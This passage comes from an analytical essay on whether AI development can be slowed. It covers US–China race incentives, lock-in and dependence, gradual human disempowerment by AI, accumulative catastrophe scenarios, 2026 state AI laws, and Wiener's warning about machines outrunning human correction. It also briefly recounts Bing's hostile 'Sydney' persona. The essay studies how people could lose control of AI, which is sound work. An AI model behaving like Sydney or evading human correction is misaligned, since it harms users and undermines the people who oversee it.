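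ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that figure of zero. It estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs. Following includes training on the outputs of American models, reusing methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes theft. If American companies withheld each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from for about six months, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

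Suppose this raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5. In the second game, the United States should then hold back whatever China does, even without an agreement. In the first game, it should hold back if China races, but would still be tempted to race if China held back. The estimate is more reassuring about a slowdown of months than one of years, because following the leader seems to be worth only about seven months. In a longer slowdown, Chinese researchers' own discoveries would matter more.

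### How a belief in inevitability comes true

In the assurance game, people can make a race happen by expecting it. If A is 60% sure that B will hold back, it gets 1.8 on average by holding back and 1.6 by racing, so it holds back. If speeches claiming that AI can't be stopped lower A's confidence to 40%, it gets 1.2 by holding back and 1.4 by racing. A races, B sees this and races too, and the speakers appear to have been right. In the prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, since both companies would have raced anyway.

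Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in the US Senate. She studied 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped their statements into themes, in passages of up to six lines. By one of her counts, ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, though she also says that 21 people testified.

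Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators shared: AI would bring enormous benefits, it was inevitable, and American companies were building it in line with American values. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach argues that Blumenthal treated a law to slow AI as impossible because he believed AI was inevitable.

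Leach's quotations show that the belief was common at the hearings, but not that it came from industry. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image in the first hearing, before Dally used it in the third. Blumenthal made his remark at a hearing where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified, and both had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. His gold rush comparison also describes people competing without rules, which a legislator could take as a reason to write some. Leach makes a stronger point when she notes that industry witnesses called AI inevitable but also warned that regulation could stall it, since both claims can't be true.

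Governments elsewhere have used similar language. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of policy documents from the United States, China, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. That study described a loop in which governments invest because AI is coming and then need AI to come because they have invested. Taylor Dotson (2015) studied how people come to see some technologies as unavoidable and treated this belief as a barrier to democratic choice.

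Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that people who fear AI, people who want to speed it up and critics of its present harms all narrow the debate by treating its path as fixed. This seems overstated. They themselves report that those who fear AI call for governments to halt or strictly regulate it, so warnings that disaster will follow unless governments act are attempts to make them act. They also report that the group they chose to represent the critics thinks people can reject AI.

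### When competition rewards restraint

Competition can also favour systems that people can control. A company that buys an AI agent to handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions, and a general doesn't want drones that choose their own targets. If reliable systems help companies win customers and armies win wars, Dafoe's mechanism should spread them just as it spreads powerful ones.

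Amodei calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce.

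A leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but Amodei admits that taking the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, improving them does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

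Competition also doesn't reliably favor safe systems when customers can't tell them from systems that only behave well in tests, or when one company can win before the failures appear. And a system its owner can control may be no safer for anyone else. For example, an accurate missile hits the city the general chose, but its accuracy doesn't protect the people there.

A more ordinary problem is that much of the harm may fall on outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $5 billion. On average, the safeguard would save the company only $4 million a year and other people $100 million. A company under pressure from rivals won't buy it.

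If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would buy the safeguard, which would save it $104 million a year. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules. But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one could pay only $400 million before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it just $8 million a year, so it still wouldn't buy the safeguard.

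## Dependence and lock-in: when stopping costs too much

Competition can push people to adopt a technology, but even after the competition ends, they may depend on it too much to give it up. Samuel Butler wrote about this dependence in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than animals and plants, with human users taking the place of natural selection. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

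Butler concluded that people should destroy every machine at once. He thought anyone who called this impossible was proving that "the mischief is already done, that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Much of the letter is a joke, including a footnote that treats the bump under a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. But its last argument depends only on whether people can do without machines, not on whether machines are alive or intelligent. In *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of the letter, a country does destroy its machines, except those that have been in use for more than 271 years. The inhabitants settle on that cutoff after a series of compromises.

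### How sensible steps add up

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the key passage, which Joy read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning whose it was. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's, but Joy felt he had to confront the reasoning. In the passage, people let machines make more decisions because the machines get better results, without anyone handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

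Joy put his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That hardly answers Kaczynski's passage, in which people lose control through gradual change. Joy thought people could still change course, but that their last chance was approaching fast. He was more worried about robots and engineered organisms that could copy themselves than about dependence.

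*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the argument to present-day AI. It expects AI systems to start with emails and paperwork and go on to run projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up, and they lose the skills they would need to take back control. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. It argues that people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The paper also tells governments that AI weapons and the careful use of AI in military command are increasingly essential, so it recommends some of the steps it warns about.

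Suppose a hospital employs 100 people to check prescriptions and buys software that catches more mistakes. Nine checkers retire each year, and the hospital doesn't replace them. Each decision is sensible, because patients are no less safe and the hospital saves nine salaries. In the first year, the hospital could switch off the software and manage fairly well. After ten years it has ten checkers left, and without the software it would have to close most of its wards.

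The decisions look sensible partly because nobody counts the value of being able to stop. A hospital that did might keep thirty checkers employed and their skills current, just as it keeps a diesel generator that it rarely needs. So an organisation can lose the ability to stop without noticing, though this is avoidable. But the thirty salaries would make the hospital more expensive than its rivals, and under enough pressure it might cut the jobs.

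### Lock-in in an urn

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a whole market can get stuck through individually sensible choices. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. If by chance more of them keep left, perhaps because a dog ran into the road on the first day, the others have a strong reason to do the same, and soon everybody does. A small payment to individual drivers wouldn't then persuade them to change sides.

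Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful to each new user as more people adopt it. Its makers learn to improve it, and other people build things that work with it. This can lead to lock-in, where the technology persists because leaving it would take more money or effort than any actor will spend.

The simplest model is an urn that starts with one ball for technology A and one for technology B. Each new adopter draws a ball at random, uses that technology, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

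| Choices so far | A balls | B balls | Chance that the next adopter chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A, A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| A, A, B | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The chance that the first three adopters all choose A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what it would be if they tossed coins. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, shows that after *n* choices, every number of A choices from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). So at the start, A's final share is as likely to be near 5% as near 50% or 95%.

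A's share does settle, however. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more changes A's share by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so early luck matters much more than late luck. If A leads by 3 balls to 1, B still has a one-in-eight chance of ending up with most of the market. If A leads by 30 to 10, its share is the same 75%, but B's chance is below one in a thousand.

Mailler also describes a process in which nobody copies anybody. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, and every adopter then tosses a coin that lands on A with that probability, so A's share is bound to approach the chosen number. The sales figures have exactly the same probabilities as in the urn, so a historian with only those figures couldn't tell whether A won 80% of the market because 80% of buyers had always wanted it or because it was lucky at the beginning.

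In this urn, both technologies usually survive. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, study urns in which the chance of choosing a technology isn't equal to its share. For example, each newcomer might ask three random users and copy the majority. If 60% of users have A, newcomers choose it about 65% of the time, and if 80% have it, they choose it about 90% of the time. Under this rule, one technology eventually takes practically the whole market, but nobody can predict at the start which one.

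### Why the next person doesn't switch

In Arthur's model, half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. In Puffert's numerical version, from *Path Dependence*, a buyer gets a value of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other when neither has any users, and every ten earlier users of a technology add 1 to its value. Buyers follow their tastes until one technology leads by more than 20 users. After that, even those who prefer the other do better with the leader, so everyone buys it. If the two kinds of buyer arrive at random, such a lead takes about 440 purchases on average to develop.

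After that, the subsidy needed to draw someone to B keeps rising. When A leads by 80 users to 50, someone who prefers B gets a payoff of 16 from A and 15 from B, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would win her over. When A leads by 180 to 50, she gets 26 from A and still 15 from B, so the subsidy has to be more than 11.

This does little harm if A and B are equally good. But Arthur also describes a case where B would be better in the long run. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 0.1 with each user, while B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3. Every buyer does better with A, so nobody buys B. The first 100 buyers get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 if they had all bought B. By then A is worth 20 to the next buyer. The first 54 people to try B instead would all get less than that, so everyone has a reason to let others go first.

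The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that this leaves out people who can see ahead. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to the early buyers and raise the price later. That would work if the company knew that B would turn out better and could afford to wait. Puffert replies that people often don't know whether a new technology will turn out better, and by the time they find out, the market may already have settled.

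### The keyboard dispute

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made QWERTY, the standard keyboard, the most famous example of lock-in. Its designer had arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that typewriter soon went out of use. David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals taught touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices used it. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, never gained more than a small share of users, although experiments seemed to show that it was much better. Arthur mentions a report that it was 35% faster.

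In 1990, Liebowitz and Margolis found that the most impressive experiments were dubious and that other studies gave Dvorak an advantage of at most 2–6%. They also showed that typists on other keyboards had won some early typing contests, so QWERTY had faced real competition. Puffert, who partly defends David, points out that they never addressed David's argument about typing schools. He also cites Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, who estimates that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

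The size of the advantage matters because it determines whether anyone is really trapped. Suppose a typist types for two hours a day and would need 100 hours to learn a new keyboard. If it made her 35% faster, she would get those hours back in about nine months of working days. If it made her 5% faster, she would need more than four years, and she might reasonably keep QWERTY.

Puffert accepts that changing keyboards wouldn't be worthwhile, but he still thinks history helped decide which one people use. QWERTY is fairly good evidence that early events can have lasting effects, but poor evidence that markets leave people with something much worse than they could have had.

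Britain's coal wagons are a better example of a costly lock-in. The railways kept using tiny wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one historian, Scott, estimates that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The railways wouldn't have saved much until a large share of the small wagons had gone. After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

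Sweden faced the problem of Arthur's island. Swedes drove on the left until the morning of 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right. Paying drivers to switch one at a time would have been useless and dangerous, but a law that moved everyone at once worked. Coordination doesn't always make switching affordable. Spain's railways have a different gauge from France's, and Puffert reports that an estimated cost of $5 billion has prevented Spain from converting them.

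### Hughes: technology that gathers momentum

Arthur's buyers choose between products, but people also depend on systems that no single buyer chooses. The historian Thomas Hughes studied the growth of electric power in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. He counted utilities, banks, engineering schools and laws as parts of the system, along with the generators and wires.

Politics had a large effect on these systems when they were new. Engineers in Chicago and London knew the same physics, but the two cities' power systems developed differently. In Chicago, Samuel Insull's private company came to supply the whole city from a few large power stations. In London, local authorities and small companies guarded their own districts, and before the First World War the city had dozens of utilities and ten different electrical frequencies.

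As the systems grew, they had more influence on how people lived. A utility needs enough generators for its busiest hour, and some of them earn nothing for the rest of the day. Suppose a city uses 100 megawatts on winter evenings, when everyone turns on the lights, but only 25 on average. Serving daytime customers costs the utility little extra, so it has a reason to find some. Insull sold cheap power to tram companies and factories, and utilities encouraged households to buy electric appliances. People who bought them needed a reliable supply, which justified a larger system.

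Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of a mature system to keep going in the same direction because it has expensive equipment, trained staff and many people whose careers depend on it. He didn't think momentum made a system unstoppable. American carmakers, for example, began to build smaller and cleaner cars after 1970, under pressure from oil prices, regulators and foreign competitors. But nobody has a good way to measure momentum in advance, so the idea is more useful for explaining why a reform was hard than for predicting whether the next one will fail.

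In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem with controlling technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is expensive. Before the First World War, for example, London could have standardised its electricity supply fairly cheaply, but few Londoners had appliances that would have made this seem urgent.

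### How much do people depend on AI?

The US Census Bureau's business survey found in 2026 that 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. If the share keeps rising at that rate, half will be using it in a little under five years. But using AI isn't the same as depending on it. A bakery that asks a chatbot to tidy up its menu and a bank that sends every loan application through a model could both count as users, though only the bank would have much trouble stopping. The adoption figures don't measure how long firms could carry on if their AI systems failed, which would be more useful to know.

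Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to stay in control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and using those products. A company can release a better model within months, but a hospital then has to test it, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and teach the staff to work differently, and the law may limit its use.

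Narayanan and Kapoor compare the adoption of AI with that of the electric motor, which took about forty years to transform factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else where it was. They gained much more when they put small motors on individual machines and redesigned the building around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of supervising AI, and they think companies have commercial reasons to avoid systems they can't control.

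The comparison with motors is less convincing for work that is already digital. Programmers took up AI quickly because they didn't need a new building to use it and could often test its code within minutes. An improved model can also reach every customer on the day of its release. AI companies rely heavily on programming, so they could come to depend on AI long before the average firm does. The national adoption rate could therefore be reassuringly low even when the industry that decides how fast AI develops already depends heavily on it.

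Slow adoption doesn't prevent lock-in. Factories took decades to electrify, and by the end their owners couldn't have gone back to steam without rebuilding them. But Narayanan and Kapoor do show that people probably have time to decide which kinds of dependence they want. A hospital can still keep some of its checkers, and a bank can insist on contracts that let it change its AI supplier.

### Does Butler's conclusion follow?

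Doug Hill gives a more careful version of Butler's argument in a post on the blog Cyborgology. He accepts that people could in theory give up the technologies they depend on, but thinks the disruption would be unbearable in practice. He calls this "de facto technological autonomy". His example is Japan after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. Activists had hoped the country's reactors would stay closed, but when Hill wrote, less than a year later, people expected most of them to reopen. Japan's economics minister had called giving up nuclear power "idealistic but very unrealistic".

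Later events have supported this example less than Hill expected. Japan ran without any reactors from September 2013 to August 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had restarted only 14 of the 54 it had before the disaster. It burned more imported gas and coal instead, which was expensive and polluting. Japan depended on electricity, but it depended on reactors much less than the minister thought. Similarly, a company might be unable to work without AI but still able to change its supplier or stop using AI to decide whom to hire.

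Butler makes a similar mistake by asking only about destroying every machine at once. People in 1863 might still have given up particular machines, or many of them slowly, like the city that gives up most of its cars over forty years. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012. Closing all its coal power stations that year would have caused blackouts, but it replaced them gradually and closed the last one in 2024. Countries also phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer gradually.

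Hendrycks and colleagues fear an entanglement that they call irreversible, but their reasons are mainly about the harm a sudden stop would do. A gradual stop may still be possible, as Britain's power grid kept running while the coal stations closed.

People can also be unable to stop using a technology without being in servitude to it. A diabetic may die without insulin, but she uses it for her own purposes, and by Chin and colleagues' definition it gives her more control over her life. Butler's word "servitude" would fit better if people depended on a system and could no longer decide what it was for. That could happen if they lost their influence over the institutions that run it, but the harm from switching it off doesn't show that they have.

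The hospital with ten checkers can't switch off its software this week. If it trains nine more people a year than it loses, it will have 100 again in ten years. But if it also takes on so many new patients that it needs nine extra checkers every year, it will never catch up. It also has to start while some of the ten are still working to teach the new ones.

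## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that institutions may become able to do without people. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, attention and consent. If AI supplies these more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

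People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed also gives people a less visible influence, which may matter more. This influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to run it. A king who lets his farmers starve will run out of food, whether or not the farmers can vote. Once AI does the farmers' work, the king can ignore them even if they strike. As with the hospital's checkers, this can happen without anyone planning it.

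### Economy, culture and the state

A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because someone pays her to work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. AI might take over that work too, and then most income would go to whoever owns the AI. Employers have strong reasons to replace workers with AI, since they can copy a trained system cheaply and don't owe it a minimum wage. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire.

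Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while people do the remaining tasks and then collapse before AI has taken over the last of them. Workers could therefore be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power, so any warning from falling wages may come late.

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as ideas and habits that compete to spread from person to person. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs can get. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without being good for anybody. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them,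 and this text ended up in later models' training data. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting.

This is the least convincing of the three cases. Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from reappearing.

The argument is stronger for governments. Even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can pay off the elite and the army while needing little from other citizens. AI could provide a similar income. It could also run surveillance and weapons,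 so a government would need fewer soldiers and have less reason to fear a revolt.

### A government that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages. It spends 10 billion on schools. Without them, people would earn less and wage taxes would bring in 15% less. The ruling party wants to cancel elections, which would let its leaders keep 10 billion for themselves, but a general strike would follow and cost the government half a year's wage taxes. The table shows, in billions, what happens as AI companies take over more of the economy.

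| Year | Wage taxes | Taxes on AI companies | Total | Revenue due to schools | Cost of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 12 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 9 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 210 | 250 | 6 | 20 |
| 30 | 16 | 484 | 500 | 2.4 | 8 |

At first, schools pay for themselves, and cancelling elections would cost the government four times what its leaders would gain. By year 10, schools cost more than they bring in. By year 30, a strike would cost the government less than its leaders would gain by cancelling elections, so the threat of one no longer deters them. The government is by then five times as rich, and no one's rights have been taken away.

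The example shows the government's incentive, but the government may not act on it. In year 30, schools would take only 2% of its budget, so it could easily afford to keep them. Governments also spend a lot on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working but still vote. Norway has earned a lot from oil for decades and is still a democracy. So people can keep influence even when a government doesn't need their money.

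But Norway also taxes wages, and it relies on Norwegians as soldiers, judges and clerks. Pensioners' votes count partly because working people run the elections and obey the results. Kulveit and colleagues worry about all these supports weakening together. No country has been through that, so Norway and the pensioners are only partial tests.

### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Workers can threaten to stop working, but people who live on a government payment have nothing to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop paying them. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from AI propaganda gains power over what they hear. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

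A country could avoid some of this by giving every citizen shares in AI companies, so that their income didn't depend on officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs.

But many of those aristocrats stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. People live well, perhaps better than before, but have less and less say in what the economy and the state are for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and shelter or lose basic freedoms.

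Rising prices can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's incomes double while the economy grows twentyfold. They can buy more of most things, but their share of all income is a tenth of what it was. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold, people can buy only a fifth as much of either as before. A government could prevent this by reserving land and electricity for households, so absolute disempowerment also requires that people have lost their influence over the government by then. That makes it a less certain prediction than relative disempowerment.

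### Kasirzadeh's account: many small harms and then a shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow route to disaster, but in her accumulative hypothesis it ends abruptly. Many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the 2040 she imagines, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

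The weed-covered lake shows why the earlier harms matter. If quarrels and false rumours cut the amount of weed the crew clears from 10 hectares a year to 6, the threshold falls from 20 hectares to 12. The weakened crew would then never get rid of the 15 hectares of weed left by a flood, though the full crew could have.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without wiping out humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic did spread around the world within months, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is also evidence of resilience.

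*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two accounts into one pathway, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. But the accounts differ on when the damage becomes irreversible. In Kasirzadeh's, this happens with the shock, and until then people can still repair the damage, as the villagers can hire more workers before the flood. In Kulveit and colleagues', it happens when people have too little influence left to win back what they have lost, which could occur without a shock, even while the economy is booming.

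Neither account claims that the step has already happened. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is "currently possible to intervene", but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to track how harms add up across parts of society, and leaves others to find the critical thresholds.

### Jedlička's objection: where is the opposition?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that reinforces a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise grows into a howl. Jedlička says they leave out feedback that counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

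He expects opposition to come from several directions. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it, even if bad management was the cause. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. Countries may also diverge, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies use AI.

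Jedlička calls the possible result a social singularity, a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect powerful AI, perhaps before such AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it. In the assurance game, by contrast, a belief that nobody could stop AI helped to start the race. The same forecast might have either effect, depending on whether people think they can still change the outcome.

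His criticism is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks how to tell when counteracting feedback is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolutions, but they expect AI to weaken all of them. Still, neither account explains how opposition might grow or when it might win.

Jedlička's historical examples don't show that either. The Luddites and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s resisted, but he admits their direct impact was often short-lived. He also says that present protests are too small to halt AI, and that a conflict the authorities suppress may strengthen the existing order. The competitive pressure that Dafoe described may erase differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the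 ones where citizens have the least influence.

### What people did in 2026

People responded actively to AI in 2026. Jedlička cites surveys showing that the public was divided over AI's effect on jobs and how far to trust it. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter on controlling the pace of development. State legislatures went further and passed laws.

In July, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, which applies to developers of the most powerful models. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, they must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and pay independent auditors to check every year that they follow the plan. Illinois is the first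 state to require such audits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on plans and incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's attorney general announced a special enforcement unit in November, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. New York has also set up a centre to test AI models, but its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

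California has a comparable law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, so their rules may in practice apply nationally.

These laws are good evidence that elected politicians can still impose duties on AI companies, but weaker evidence that they can overrule those companies. The Illinois House passed its bill 110 to 0, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, as CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The maximum fine is $3 million per violation, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to pay for audits. The bill gives private citizens no right to sue.

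The laws are also mainly about disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than gradual disempowerment. A company could comply fully and still replace all its workers.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closer to what worries Kulveit and colleagues, because it regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This suggests that resistance is harder when it interferes with the ordinary use of AI, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

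The federal government has also tried to limit what states can do. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft bill in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. But the Democrats will control the House from January, and Broadband Breakfast says the leading bill there is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. This looks much more like Jedlička's conflict between organised groups than a society that hasn't noticed anything.

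### Resistance needs leverage

The opponents of AI that Jedlička describes would use strikes, votes and protests. Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply, which is that these work largely because institutions need people. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI because the studios couldn't make shows without them. AI companies have a reason to listen to their employees as long as they need them to build the next model.

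Suppose people do 60% of a country's work. If a tenth of them strike, they stop 6% of it. If people do only 20%, three in ten have to strike to stop as much. If they do 5%, even a strike by everyone stops less than that. So opposition gains power only if it grows faster than people's share of the work shrinks.

This calculation treats all work as equally important. A few hundred electricians who keep data centres running may have more power than a million office workers. People who lose their jobs also keep their legal right to vote, and people can use the leverage they have now to pass laws that will be hard to repeal later. It is uncertain whether officials would still enforce those laws, but Jedlička's opposition only has to succeed once, early enough, to change what happens afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend taxes on AI and compulsory human oversight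 while people can still demand them, so much of the disagreement is about timing.

### What would settle it

Labour's share of national income is the easiest thing to measure. If it stays near 60%, workers still have most of the economic leverage they had before AI. If it falls far, they have probably lost some, unless they own enough of the AI companies to compensate. But the share may give little warning, because wages could rise until shortly before they collapse.

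Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how many major business decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Anyone who collects such figures should also check how thorough the human review is, because an official who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each.

The most direct measure is how often people succeed in overturning a decision. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should succeed less often, even where many object. If Jedlička is right, objections should lead to strikes and laws that make success more common again, at least in some countries.

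The raw success rate could mislead, though. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to judge claims, and the share of appeals that succeed falls from 30% to 3%. The AI may be making fewer mistakes, or the officials who hear appeals may have stopped questioning it. The office could find out by sending 100 deliberately wrong decisions to appeal. If officials correct 90 of them, the appeals process still works and the AI is probably making fewer mistakes. If they correct only 10, claimants have little chance of getting a wrong decision changed, even though people still hear their appeals.

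## Machines that act and improve faster than people can respond

An official who has 72 seconds for each decision may be unable to correct a machine even though she has the authority to overrule it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task first, making their criticism "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He therefore thought many people at the time were wrong in practice to assume that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, and that they could therefore always step in and change it.

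People can lose control of a machine that is faster than they are, even if it isn't more intelligent. Wiener's example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

He also pointed out that people need information as well as power. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but still fall over because he can't feel where his limbs are. A factory owner may be free to stop his machines at any time and still go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he has made too many bottles. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

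Wiener advised people to be quite sure, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one they really want. The factory owner can do this by setting a maximum stock of bottles. It is much harder when nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

### What a delay costs

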